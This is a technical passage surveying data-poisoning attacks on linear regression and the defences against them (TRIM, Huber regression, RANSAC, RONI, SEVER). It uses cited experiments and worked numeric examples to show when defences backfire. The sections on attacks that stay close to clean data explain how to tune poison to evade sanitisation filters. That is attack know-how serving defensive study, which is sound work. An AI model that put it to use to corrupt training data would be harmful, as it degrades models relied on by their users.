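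Müller and colleagues also favour overestimating when the defender has to guess. In their larger test, on all 26 datasets, they set TRIM's guess to 14% while the actual poison level ranged from 0% to 10%. They compared each defended model with one trained on clean data and found that TRIM still left a significant loss for some types of model. Their own variant, iTrim, estimates how much to delete. It did better than TRIM, especially when the actual level was far below 14%.

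The runs without poison are the most informative for this question, because any loss relative to the clean model must then come from removing data. Müller and colleagues do not give a separate figure for these runs, but iTrim's advantage at low levels of poison suggests that TRIM made the model worse at those levels by deleting clean points.

Averages over such a varied collection can hide large differences. The *plastic* dataset has 2 inputs and 1,650 records, while a house-price dataset has 248 inputs and 1,460 records. A guess of 14% deletes 12.3% of the training points, which roughly doubles the variance of the coefficients. The approximation predicts that, without an attack, this would raise the error of an unpenalised linear model by 0.3% on the first dataset and by about 22% on the second. The second dataset is well outside the conditions the approximation was made for, and the penalties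 that several of the models used would reduce the 22% figure. Even so, an overestimate that is harmless on the *plastic* dataset could substantially raise the error on the house-price dataset.

The variance multiplier also rises faster than the share of data removed. Under Gaussian noise, going from 0% to 10% removal adds 0.8 to the multiplier, while going from 30% to 40% adds 3.2. For a defender who expects 5% poison, deleting 10% as a safety margin adds a moderate amount of variance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate of the poisoned share can harm both clean and poisoned models. They set the defences that use a preset removal share to reject 40% of the points, because their attacks poisoned up to 45%. When only 10% of the points are poisoned, that setting deletes at least a third of the clean points, even if it catches all the poison.

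Instead of fixing the share of points to remove, a defender can fix a cut-off and delete only points whose residuals exceed a chosen number of standard deviations. The number of deletions can then grow if an attack adds many extreme points. Johansen and Nielsen (2015), in *Asymptotic theory of outlier detection algorithms for linear time series regression models*, call the fraction of points that such a rule wrongly flags its gauge. With a cut-off of 2.58 on clean Gaussian data, the gauge is about 1% and the variance multiplier is only 1.09. However, the defender has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, so if poison inflates the estimate, the cut-off moves outwards and more of the poison survives. The cut-off also doesn't protect against bias, because a rare clean point can lie as far from the line as a poisoned one.

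## Checking a defence's assumptions against the data

In the 2018 tests by Jagielski and colleagues, Huber regression more than tripled the error of a poisoned model, even though it deletes no data. The older defences in those tests all assume something about the data, such as that poisoned points have ordinary inputs or that inputs are uncorrelated with each other. Checking whether the data met these assumptions helps explain much of the harm.

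### The 2018 comparison

The tests used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, which covered Warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. A third of each dataset, about 467 records, supplied the clean training points, and the rest went to validation and testing. Jagielski and colleagues set the poisoned share at 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%, and averaged the results over five runs. They reported the defences' results for LASSO and for ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the squared weights. For each combination of model and dataset, they used the optimised attack that had done the most damage.

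The fullest figures are for ridge regression on house prices:

| Model | Test error as a multiple of the unpoisoned model's | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60 | |
| TRIM | about 1 | 98% |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 92% |
| RONI | 71 | −18% |
| Huber regression | 198 | −228% |

The paper reports some of these results relative to the undefended model and others relative to the unpoisoned one, so the table converts them. The table also treats the RANSAC figure as coming from the same test as the others, which the paper's wording suggests but does not confirm. If it does, RANSAC removed most of the damage in that test. Jagielski and colleagues report that RANSAC did worse than no defence in some of the other ridge tests, but they don't say by how much.

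Huber regression probably did even worse in another test, where its error reached 1,295 times TRIM's. TRIM's error was never more than about 6% below the unpoisoned model's, and no attack raised the undefended model's error to more than 156 times the unpoisoned model's. If these figures are comparable, Huber regression's error in that test was at least 7.8 times the undefended model's.

A fifth method, which Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published in 2013, raised the error to as much as 63,087 times the undefended model's. Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs because its results varied so much.

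Poor settings do not obviously explain why the older methods did worse. Jagielski and colleagues tried five thresholds for Huber regression, five sample sizes for RANSAC and nine settings for Chen's method, and kept the best each time. They do not say which data they used to choose the best settings. Clean data would have favoured these methods, but poisoned data could have led to a bad choice. TRIM also had an advantage, because they gave it the exact number of clean training points.

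### Why Huber regression can do worse than least squares

Huber regression replaces the squared residual r² with

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\ 2\delta|r|-\delta^2 & \text{if } |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Once a record's residual exceeds the threshold δ, the record's influence on the line stops growing with the residual. But its influence on the slope also depends on how far its input lies from the middle of the data, which the formula doesn't limit.

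The dosing example shows both sides of this. With a threshold of 2 mg, the test errors are as follows:

| False records added to the five real patients | Undefended | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|
| One 70 kg patient on 65 mg | 25 | 0.2 |
| One 110 kg patient on 25 mg | 41 | 4 |
| One 150 kg patient on 25 mg | 57 | 71 |
| Two 110 kg patients on 25 mg | 61 | 97 |

Huber regression removes nearly all the damage from the false dose and most of the damage from a single false weight of 110 kg. It increases the damage when the false weight is more extreme or there are two false records.

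This happens because the fit settles where the records' pulls on the slope balance. A record's pull is its distance from 70 kg, the real patients' average weight, multiplied by its residual, which counts only up to the cap of 2 mg. Four of the real patients lie 20, 10, 10 and 20 kg away, or 60 kg in total, so their combined pull is 60 × 2 = 120 if all four residuals reach the cap. A false record at 110 kg can pull with at most 40 × 2 = 80, so the line stays near the real patients. At 150 kg the false record could pull with 80 × 2 = 160, so the fit settles only when the line passes within 1.5 mg of it, which reduces its pull to 80 × 1.5 = 120.

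At that point the cap limits only the clean data. The real patients' residuals run up to 14 mg but pull on the line no harder than a 2 mg residual would, while the false record's residual is too small for the cap to affect. Least squares has no cap, so the real patients' large residuals keep the line closer to them.

Theoretical results are consistent with the example. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, summarise classical results showing that a single point whose input and recorded value are both corrupted can have an unlimited effect on Huber regression. They also prove that if a filter first removes points whose inputs distort the spread of the data, Huber regression achieves nearly the best possible error rate, under certain assumptions about the clean data. The method's weakness is therefore its handling of unusual inputs, and capping residuals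 remains useful once those inputs have been dealt with separately.

### RANSAC, RONI and Chen's method

RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many of the other points lie far from it. If too many do, it discards the model and draws another sample. Jagielski and colleagues accepted a model when it had fewer outliers than there were poisoned points, so RANSAC also relied on a number that a real defender would not know.

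The method depends on eventually drawing a sample with little or no poison. An unpenalised linear model with k coefficients needs at least k points, and the chance that k random points are all clean is roughly

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{k}$$

When 20% of the data are poisoned, a random sample with as many points as the model has coefficients has about a 1 in 5 chance of being clean for 7 coefficients, and 1 in 18 for 13. For the house-price data, which have 274 inputs and hence 275 coefficients, the chance is about 2 in 10²⁷. Smaller samples are more likely to be clean, but they do not contain enough information to determine the coefficients. Even a sample of 25, the smallest that Jagielski and colleagues tried, would be clean only once in about 265 draws. RANSAC can still do well with a slightly poisoned sample, as it apparently did on house prices, but it no longer has the guarantee that makes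 it attractive when there are few inputs.

RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, trains a model with and without each point and rejects the point if including it raises the error on a validation sample too much. It was designed for spam filters, where one email containing every word in the dictionary can noticeably harm the filter. In these regression tests, each point had only a small effect, so RONI had little to detect.

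A second problem is that the validation sample may itself contain outliers, as Jagielski and colleagues note. They used 50 records and averaged over five trials. If the sample comes from training data with 20% poison, about ten of the 50 records will be poisoned. A clean point that moves the model away from the poison can then raise the validation error, so RONI may reject it. The paper doesn't report how many clean and poisoned points RONI rejected, so it is unclear how much of the 18% increase came from this problem.

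Chen's method selects inputs rather than records. It ranks each input by its dot product with the recorded values, leaving extreme terms out of the sum. This works if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because each dot product is then proportional to the coefficient that least squares would give that input. House-price data don't meet these conditions. Suppose price depends only on floor area, and the number of rooms rises and falls exactly with floor area. If all three variables are scaled alike, each dot product implies a coefficient of 1. A model that uses both inputs with these coefficients predicts twice the correct deviation from the average price.

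This error would occur without any poison. Jagielski and colleagues relaxed the requirement of equal variance in their own implementation, but handling correlations would have required a robust way to invert a matrix, which they left out of the study. The factor of 63,087 is therefore a warning about using the method on correlated data, and is little evidence of how well it resists poisoning when its assumptions hold.

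### A retest with the records shuffled

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, repeated much of the comparison and found a problem with TRIM's result. In the code for the 2018 study, the poisoned records came after the clean ones. TRIM was supposed to start from a random subset, but the code started it from the first n records, where n was the number of clean records. Its first fit therefore used exactly the clean data.

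TRIM can get stuck, as it did in the dosing example whenever its first fit included the false record. The 2018 code always gave TRIM a first fit without poisoned records. The result within 1% of the unpoisoned model therefore shows that TRIM stays near a good solution if it starts there, but it is weak evidence that TRIM can find one.

Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the records before running TRIM. They used the 2018 attack with poisoned shares of up to 20%, and compared each defence with undefended ridge regression on five datasets. House and Loan are versions of the 2018 data. OMNeT comes from a simulated radio network, Grid concerns the stability of an electrical grid, and Machine concerns computer performance. The last three columns give the defence gain when the attack starts by pushing recorded values to the ends of their range:

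| Dataset | Inputs | Clean training points | Coefficients per clean point | Huber | RANSAC | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | 840 | 0.33 | −100% | −53% | 38% |
| OMNeT | 111 | 502 | 0.22 | −29% | −20% | −32% |
| Loan | 88 | 840 | 0.11 | −22% | −33% | 2% |
| Machine | 6 | 125 | 0.06 | 36% | 70% | 86% |
| Grid | 12 | 840 | 0.02 | 7% | 6% | 7% |

A milder version of the attack changed the sizes of these gains but none of their signs. Huber regression and RANSAC made the model worse on all three datasets with many inputs, and better on both datasets with few. TRIM made the model worse only on OMNeT. The ridge penalty there was 0.0002, compared with at least 0.017 on the other datasets, so the model could fit poisoned points more closely. That may be why TRIM failed on OMNeT and not on House, but nobody has tested this.

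In the retest, every defence performed about as well as undefended ridge when there was no poison, so the losses on House, Loan and OMNeT appeared only under attack. This also helps to rule out a simpler explanation for the 2018 results, that Huber regression had a weaker penalty on large weights than the ridge model. Jagielski and colleagues do not say whether the penalties were the same. With 275 coefficients and 467 clean points, a weaker penalty could have raised the error even without poison.

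The table is more reliable for the direction of each change in error than for its size. Weerasinghe and colleagues write that the attack raised the undefended model's error on House by 25.6%. If that were right, even perfect removal of the poison could reduce the error by only about 20%, yet TRIM reduced it by 38% and one of their own defences by 87%. The 25.6% may be a misprint for a 25.6-fold increase.

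### Why Huber regression withstood the Warfarin attack

The Warfarin test by Müller and colleagues seems to contradict all this. With 2% poison, the mean absolute error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, while that of Huber regression stayed almost unchanged at 8.46, which is 23% lower than poisoned ridge regression. Huber regression also held up much better than most models on average across 26 datasets, with poison equal to as much as 10% of the clean data.

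The most likely reason is that the two attacks change different parts of the data. Müller and colleagues' Flip attack falsifies only the recorded values, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues class it as a label-manipulation attack. The poisoned records therefore have about as much leverage as real ones, and Huber regression limits the influence of their large residuals. In the house-price test with ridge regression, Jagielski and colleagues' attack adjusted inputs and recorded values together, so it could create records with unusual inputs and pull the model towards them.

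This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of these studies tested Huber regression against both attacks on the same data with the same poisoned share. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020), a theoretical paper on regression with corrupted data, does support the distinction, suggesting that corrupted inputs and corrupted recorded values may be largely separate problems that each need their own remedy.

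The failures occurred when the attack could change the inputs and the model also had many coefficients for each training point. The number of inputs alone cannot explain the contrast, because Huber regression withstood Flip on Müller and colleagues' version of the Warfarin data, which has 177 inputs, more than Loan or OMNeT. An attack on the inputs is not always enough either, since Huber regression improved the model on Machine and Grid under the 2018 attack. For an unpenalised linear model, the ratio of coefficients to training points is the average leverage of a training point. This ratio is about 0.05 in the Warfarin test, close to the figure for Machine and well below those for Loan, OMNeT and House.

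The share of poisoned data probably matters too. In the dosing example, two false records did far more damage than one, and the 2018 attack used a share of poison up to ten times that in the Warfarin test. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given Müller and colleagues' results at higher levels of poisoning, although an average over 26 datasets could hide a few on which Huber regression failed.

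Jagielski and colleagues instead argue that the defences fail because the poisoned points are "inliers", which resemble the clean data closely enough to escape methods designed for outliers. Weerasinghe and colleagues similarly suggest that poison does not stand out among many noisy inputs. Such points could still have high leverage, because values that are ordinary in their own columns can form an unusual combination. But Jagielski and colleagues also observe that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range, which suggests that at least some had extreme inputs. Neither paper reports the leverage of its poisoned points, which would help to settle the question.

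An ordinary-looking record can gain leverage through a rare category. To use a category such as roofing material in a linear model, Jagielski and colleagues gave each possible material its own column, with a 1 for houses that have it and a 0 for the rest. This turned the 81 original columns of the house-price data into 275, including the sale price. Suppose only two of the 467 clean training houses have a particular roof. If 20% of the training data is poisoned, the attacker controls about 117 records, and five with that roof would outnumber the two real examples. Huber regression puts the same cap on the pull of each of the seven records, so the five false ones can largely determine the coefficient for that roof. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* states that no method can handle corrupted inputs when the data contain rare features.

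A defender can check for much of this before choosing a method. The number of coefficients per training point and the number of records in each category take seconds to compute. It also helps to know who can change the inputs. If contributors supply only the recorded value, as when a laboratory measures samples that the defender prepared, Huber regression is a reasonable choice. If they supply whole records, the defender should test against an attack that changes the inputs as well, because a test using only false recorded values could make Huber regression look much safer than it is.

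## When clean points look worse than poisoned ones

TRIM can make a model worse even when the defender gives it the exact number of poisoned points and its search finds the best solution. Poisoned points pull the fit towards themselves, which shrinks their own residuals and enlarges those of clean points on the far side. When clean points have the largest residuals, TRIM deletes them. Without them, the next fit moves closer to the poisoned points, and the residuals of any clean points left on the far side grow even larger.

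In the dosing example, a single false record with high leverage made clean points look worse than poisoned ones, and more random starts would have solved the problem. A large enough group of poisoned points can have the same effect without unusual inputs, and extra starts may not help then.

### Masking and swamping

The first half of this failure, in which poisoned points go undetected, is the masking effect described earlier. The second half, in which regular points appear to be outliers, is called swamping in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026). When TRIM deletes exactly as many points as were poisoned, it deletes one clean point for every poisoned point it keeps.

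Groups of outliers are the main danger. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, explains that an outlying group can pull the estimated mean so far towards itself that normal points look anomalous. In simulations with 2,000 samples per scenario, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that masking was worse when the large values formed a dense cluster. Swamping was common whenever a test judged a whole block of points at once, even if the data contained only one large outlier.

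### The reversal in a hundred values

Suppose a clean training set has 35 values at −1 and 35 at +1, and the model can only predict one number for every point. The best prediction is 0, with a test error of 1. An attacker adds 30 values at 1.5, so 30% of the training set is now poisoned. The undefended model predicts the mean of all 100 values, 0.45, and its test error is 1 + 0.45² = 1.20.

| Group | Number of values | Size of residual, undefended (prediction 0.45) | Size of residual after TRIM (prediction 1.07) |
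|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at −1 | 35 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
| Clean, at +1 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Poisoned, at 1.5 | 30 | 1.05 | 0.43 |

A single poisoned value at 1.5 among the 70 clean ones would have a residual of 1.48, well above the largest clean residual of 1.02, and TRIM would delete it. Thirty such values together pull the fit closer to 1.5, which shrinks their residuals and makes them harder to detect.

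TRIM has to delete 30 values, and the 35 largest residuals all belong to the clean values at −1. It therefore deletes 30 of those and no poison. The mean of the remaining 70 values is

$$\frac{5\times(-1)+35\times 1+30\times 1.5}{70}=\frac{75}{70}\approx 1.07$$

and the test error is 1 + 1.07² = 2.15, a gain of −79%. The poisoned share of the data has risen from 30% to 43%. The next round deletes the same 30 values, so TRIM stops.

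*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) describes the goal of robust statistics as a fit close to the one the data would have given without the outliers. Here that fit is 0. The undefended model misses it by 0.45 and TRIM by 1.07.

The harm builds up over several rounds if the clean values are spread out. Suppose the 70 clean values lie evenly between −2 and 2 instead, with the poison still at 1.5. The undefended prediction is 0.45. The first round of trimming deletes clean values from both ends, but more from the lower end, which moves the prediction to 0.90. The second round deletes only low values and moves the prediction to 1.13, where it stays. Test error rises 70%, from 1.54 to 2.62.

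Telling TRIM to delete fewer points reduces the harm but does not reverse it. These are the results for the original 100 values when TRIM starts from the undefended fit:

| Removal share q | Prediction | Training MSE on the points kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 0.39 | 2.15 |
| 40% | 1.21 | 0.06 | 2.46 |

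As in the dosing example, training error falls while test error rises.

Examining points one at a time doesn't expose the poison either. Deleting one poisoned value lowers the undefended prediction by 0.011, while deleting one clean value at −1 raises it by 0.015, so the clean values again look more influential. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) recounts several attempts to deal with this, including Atkinson's 1986 proposal to find candidate outliers with least median of squares, a robust relative of LTS, and then confirm them individually. The first step would also fail on these 100 values, because least median of squares predicts the middle of the narrowest band that holds half the data, and that band runs from 1 to 1.5.

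### Why better optimisation would not help

When TRIM got stuck in the dosing example, its objective still ranked the correct solution first. Here the objective itself prefers the wrong one. For a model that predicts a single number, the best 70 values to keep always form an unbroken run in sorted order. TRIM can therefore delete j of the values at −1 and 30 − j of the poisoned values, for any j from 0 to 30. The training MSE on the kept values is

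$$1+\frac{1.25\,j}{70}-\left(\frac{2.5\,j}{70}\right)^{2}$$

This equals 1.00 if TRIM deletes all the poison (j = 0). It rises to 1.06 at j = 7, then falls to 0.39 at j = 30, where TRIM deletes no poison. The harmful solution therefore has the lowest trimmed loss, and a perfect search would return it.

TRIM also stays at the correct solution if it starts there. On these 100 values, starting from exactly the clean records, as the 2018 code does, would give a prediction of 0 and a test error of 1.00, and TRIM would look perfect. Only about 0.2% of random starts lead to the same result.

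More random starts can make the outcome worse. Suppose the attacker puts 15 values at 1 and 15 at 2, instead of all 30 at 1.5. The undefended prediction is still 0.45. With about three-quarters of random starts, TRIM now deletes the 15 values at 2 and 15 of the clean values at −1, which gives a test error of 1.18, slightly better than no defence. With the other quarter, it deletes 30 clean values, and the test error is 2.15 as before. The second solution has the lower trimmed loss (0.49 compared with 0.82), so a defender who ran twenty starts and kept the solution with the lowest loss would end up with it more than 99% of the time.

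The underlying difficulty is that the data alone don't show which values are false. The same 100 values as in the version with all the poison at 1.5 could have come from a clean set with 5 values at −1, 35 at +1 and 30 at 1.5, to which the attacker added 30 values at −1. In that case, TRIM's answer of 1.07 would be exactly right. A method that sees only these values must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. Only outside information, such as a few trusted points, can distinguish the two cases.

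The undefended model does reasonably well because its prediction, 0.45, is between the best predictions under the two histories. It adds 0.20 to the lowest possible test error under the first history and 0.39 under the second. TRIM adds 1.15 under the first and nothing under the second.

### How much poison the reversal takes

Let the poison sit at a value a greater than 1, with the clean values still split equally between −1 and +1. If the poisoned share is ε, the undefended model predicts εa. A clean value at −1 then has a residual of size 1 + εa, and a poisoned value has a residual of a − εa. The clean residual is larger when

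$$1+\varepsilon a > a-\varepsilon a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon>\frac{a-1}{2a}$$

The threshold is 17% for poison at 1.5 and 33% for poison at 3, so a smaller share of poison causes the reversal when it lies closer to the clean data. For poisoned shares of up to a third, comparing the trimmed loss of the two solutions gives the same inequality, so the wrong solution starts to have the lower loss at the same threshold.

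This table shows what happens on either side of the threshold in a large dataset, where random starts make little difference:

| Poison at | Threshold share | Undefended test error at the threshold | Gain just below the threshold | Gain just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.2% | −0.7% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 1.02 | 1.5% | −4.6% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 1.06 | 5.9% | −18% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.25 | 20% | −60% |
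| 3 | 33% | 2.00 | 50% | −150% |

Just below the threshold, TRIM removes all the poison and the prediction returns to 0, but just above it, trimming leaves the prediction twice as far from 0 as the poison alone did. A small increase in poison can therefore turn a helpful defence into a harmful one, and a test at a single poisoned share can easily miss the change. Poison placed closer to the clean data reaches the threshold at a smaller share, but trimming then does less damage, so an attacker has to balance the two.

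Centofanti and colleagues write that all robust methods designed for outlying records need at least half of the records to be clean to distinguish the true model from a competing one created by the contamination. In the main example, 70% of the values are clean, and TRIM still chooses the competing model. A clean majority is not enough if half of the clean values lie closer to the poison than to the other clean values. The share of clean values needed approaches 50% only as the poison moves infinitely far away.

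TRIM does limit the damage extreme values can do. When 30% of the data is poisoned, the reversal occurs only if the poison lies below 2.5. The defended model's test error reaches 3.25 just below that value, and TRIM removes all the poison above it. The undefended model's error has no such limit and passes 3.25 once the poison lies beyond 5. If an attacker has to put all 30 values in one place but can place them beyond 5, a defender who cares only about the worst case should still prefer TRIM.

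### What TRIM's guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound on TRIM's error that makes no assumptions about how the attacker chooses the poison. Let n be the number of clean training points and p the number of poisoned ones, with p less than n. If TRIM finds the best solution θ̂, then at least one group D′ of n − p clean points satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{n}{n-p}\;L(D_{\text{clean}},\theta^{*})$$

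where θ* is the model trained on the clean data alone and L is again the training loss. For a model without a penalty, the proof has three steps.

1. The full set of n clean points is one of the subsets that TRIM could keep. The best subset therefore has a loss no higher than that of the clean data.
2. TRIM keeps n points, of which at most p are poisoned, so at least n − p are clean.
3. The squared residuals of those clean points cannot add up to more than the total for all the kept points. Dividing by n − p instead of n gives the factor in the bound.

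In the worked example, n is 70 and p is 30, so the bound guarantees that some set of 40 clean points has a mean squared error of at most 70/40 × 1 = 1.75. The 40 clean points that TRIM kept have a mean squared error of 0.54, well below that limit. But the bound doesn't cover the 30 clean points that TRIM deleted, each of which has a squared error of 4.29. Over all 70 clean points, the mean squared error is 2.15, which exceeds 1.75.

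Jagielski and colleagues fill this gap with an informal argument that, if p/n is small enough, the error on any such group of clean points should be close to the error on all of them. They conclude that the worst possible error is at most 1.25 times the clean model's when p/n is no more than 20%. The assumption is reasonable for a group chosen at random, but TRIM chooses the group because the model fits it well.

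A second invented dataset shows that this conclusion can fail. It has 100 clean values, 80 at 0 and 20 at 10, plus 20 poisoned values at −9, so p/n is exactly 20%. A model trained on the clean data predicts 2 and has a test error of 16. The undefended model predicts 0.17 and has a test error of 19.4. TRIM's lowest-loss solution deletes the 20 clean values at 10 and predicts −1.8. Its test error is 30.4, which is 1.9 times the clean model's and a gain of −57%. The formal guarantee still holds because the 80 clean values at 0 have a mean squared error of 3.2, well under the limit of 20.

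A defender can therefore rely on the theorem for most of the clean data, but not for a minority that TRIM deletes. Extending the bound to all clean points would require assuming that no small group of them contributes a large part of the error.

### The same failure on a sloping line

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the failure in artificial data with one input. They draw the clean inputs evenly from −5 to 5 and set each recorded value to 0.8 times the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. In one comparison they give TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, which they acknowledge favours the defence. They try poisoned shares of 20%, 24% and 30%, and report that TRIM misses some of the poison when the share is above about 24%.

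A defended model can miss some poison without being worse than the undefended one, so the stronger evidence of harm is the example described earlier, in which TRIM's line ended up further from the clean line than the undefended line did. A third example varies how close the poison lies to the clean data. TRIM easily filters out the poison when the attack aims only at damage, but when the attack gives up some damage to stay closer to the clean points, TRIM misses the poison and the line shifts. All three examples are illustrations, so the 24% figure applies to this set-up and is not a general limit.

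Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that TRIM fails because the poison shifts the model until the clean points' average error approaches or exceeds that of the poisoned points. They leave further tests to future work. The example with values at −1, +1 and 1.5 supports the general idea but suggests that the failure can start earlier. In that example, the two groups' mean squared residuals become equal when 28% of the points are poisoned, but TRIM starts deleting clean points at 17%. TRIM deletes the points with the largest residuals, and the clean points furthest from the poison can have larger residuals than the poison long before the average clean point does.

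Leverage makes poison easier to hide on a sloping line. Suppose 24% of the training points are poisoned and sit at a single spot above or below the clean line. If their input is 0, in the middle of the range, the least squares line moves 24% of the way towards them. If their input is 5, at the end of the range, it moves 56% of the way, so their residuals are less than half their true distance from the clean line. An attacker who can choose the inputs can therefore hide the same error in the recorded values with fewer poisoned points, even if all the inputs stay within the clean range.

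## Attacks that stay close to the clean data

An attacker can choose how close the poisoned points lie to the clean data. A point far from the fitted line does more damage, but a defence finds it more easily. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this choice into their 2026 attack and tested it on four real datasets. In many of their linear regression tests, TRIM, Huber regression and a third defence, SEVER, made the model worse than it was with no defence.

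The idea of designing poison to pass a filter came from classification, where a model predicts a category such as spam. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past a broad range of common sanitisation methods, including detectors that look for points far from their nearest neighbours. Such attacks can treat a particular defence's rules as hard limits on the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider optimising under these limits too difficult in practice, and use an adjustable penalty instead.

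### The trade between damage and concealment

The attacker tries to maximise

$$w\times\text{damage}-(1-w)\times\text{detectability}$$

where w, the effectiveness weight, lies between 0 and 1 (the 2026 study calls it α). Damage is the undefended model's error on clean validation points after training on the poisoned data. Detectability measures how far the poisoned points stray from where clean points usually lie. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at w = 0 only about concealment.

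Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure how detectable a poisoned point is by its distance r from the line fitted to clean data, in units of the clean residuals' standard deviation. For a single point, the risk of detection is proportional to (r² − 1)², which is lowest, at 0, when r = 1 and rises to 9 at r = 2 and 64 at r = 3. With Gaussian noise, about 32% of clean points lie more than one standard deviation from the clean line. Even a defender who knew that line and deleted the furthest points first would therefore delete nearly a third of the clean data before reaching a poisoned point at r = 1.

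The attacker therefore does not need to know which defence is in use. TRIM uses large residuals to identify suspect points and SEVER uses large gradients, and a point that resembles clean data tends to have neither. The attacker does need to know the training data, the type of model and the line fitted to clean data, because the calculation as formulated uses all three. An outsider who controls a few sensors would usually have to estimate them.

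Damage and detectability are measured in different units, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale both. In an artificial example without rescaling, the poisoned points were outliers at w = 1 but already sat among the clean points at w = 0.6, because the detectability term outweighed the damage term. Rescaling makes this change more gradual. Even then, w = 0.3 does not correspond to a fixed distance from the clean line, so the poison can be more conspicuous on one dataset than on another.

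The optimisation finds good solutions but not necessarily the best ones, so the experiments may understate what a capable attacker could do.

### How SEVER scores a point

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed a deletion method that considers how each point pulls on the model's coefficients, not just its residual. In linear regression, that pull is the point's gradient, its inputs multiplied by its residual.

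1. Fit the model to all the points.
2. Compute every point's gradient g, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by how far its gradient extends in that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Delete the points with the highest scores, refit the model to the rest, and repeat.

SEVER is based on the idea that poisoned points can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a consistent direction. Such gradients increase the variance of the gradients along that direction, which step 3 detects. Unlike TRIM, SEVER never readmits a point it has deleted.

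In the dosing example with the false weight, a rule based on residuals deleted the 90 kg patient instead of the false record. When the weights are scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, SEVER's score is 436 for the false record, 180 for the 90 kg patient and at most 16 for anyone else. SEVER deletes the false record first because its residual is almost the same size as the 90 kg patient's, but its weight is much more unusual.

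This advantage disappears when the poison has ordinary inputs. For a model that predicts the same number for every point, the gradient is the residual (apart from its sign), so SEVER ranks points in the same order as TRIM. On the hundred values in the previous section, SEVER would also delete clean values at −1 first.

Poisoned points are also harder to identify by the size of their gradients when they make up a large share of the data. At the least-squares solution, the gradients of all the points sum to zero, so the clean points' gradients exactly cancel those of the poisoned points. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the average clean gradient is therefore ε/(1 − ε) times as large as the average poisoned gradient and points the opposite way. That ratio is 11% when 10% of the data is poisoned and 82% when 45% is, so at high shares a score based on gradient size does little to separate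 the two groups.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee for SEVER that does not weaken as the number of inputs grows, as long as the clean gradients are not too spread out. The proof covers a version that stops deleting points once the gradients' variance falls below a threshold. Their experiments use a simpler version that deletes a fixed fraction of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds. Without the stopping rule, SEVER deletes clean points even when there is no poison, just as TRIM does.

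### The experiment on four datasets

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use. Each result is an average over ten random splits of these sizes:

| Dataset | Training points | Validation points | Test points | Inputs | Poisoned points at the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 1,008 | 2,353 | 88 | 1,512 |
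| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 480 | 1,119 | 28 | 720 |
| Boston Housing | 253 | 76 | 177 | 13 | 114 |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 2,960 | 6,907 | 16 | 4,440 |

They replaced clean training points with poison in six batches, each about 7.5% of the training set, giving poisoned shares of 0%, 7.5%, 15%, 22.5%, 30%, 37.5% and 45%. They optimised the batches one at a time, keeping earlier ones fixed.

The defences were tested at w = 1, 0.3 and 0.1. At w = 0.1, damage still has some weight, but concealment dominates. The linear models had no penalty on large coefficients, because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a penalty too small to matter.

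TRIM and SEVER each deleted 40% of the training points regardless of how many were poisoned, even when none were. For Huber regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried a range of thresholds.

### Where the defences helped and where they backfired

The undefended model's error rose with w on all four datasets, so hiding the poison cost the attacker some damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the stealthy attacks caused significant errors. They plot the gains as curves instead of listing values, and describe these patterns:

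| Attack or defence | Reported pattern in linear regression |
|---|---|
| Damage only (w = 1) | Some defences helped only at low shares, for example below 15%, and raised the error at higher ones |
| Mostly concealment (w = 0.1) | Most defences had a negative gain |
| TRIM and SEVER | In most cases they did well at low shares and worse at high ones |
| Huber regression | Poor at different values of w on every dataset except Appliances |

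The losses at w = 1 show that even conspicuous poison can make a defence backfire if there are enough poisoned points to cause the reversal described in the previous section. The defences that delete data were most useful when the poison was conspicuous and made up a small share of the training set.

A percentage gain doesn't show how large the error was to begin with. A model that always predicts zero, which after the usual scaling is the average recorded value, has a normalised error of 1. A gain of −50% could mean that error rose from 0.10 to 0.15, which leaves a useful model, or from 0.80 to 1.20, which leaves one worse than predicting the average for everyone. Checking the starting error matters most for negative gains under stealthy attacks, because these attacks leave the undefended error lower, and the same rise is a larger percentage of a smaller error.

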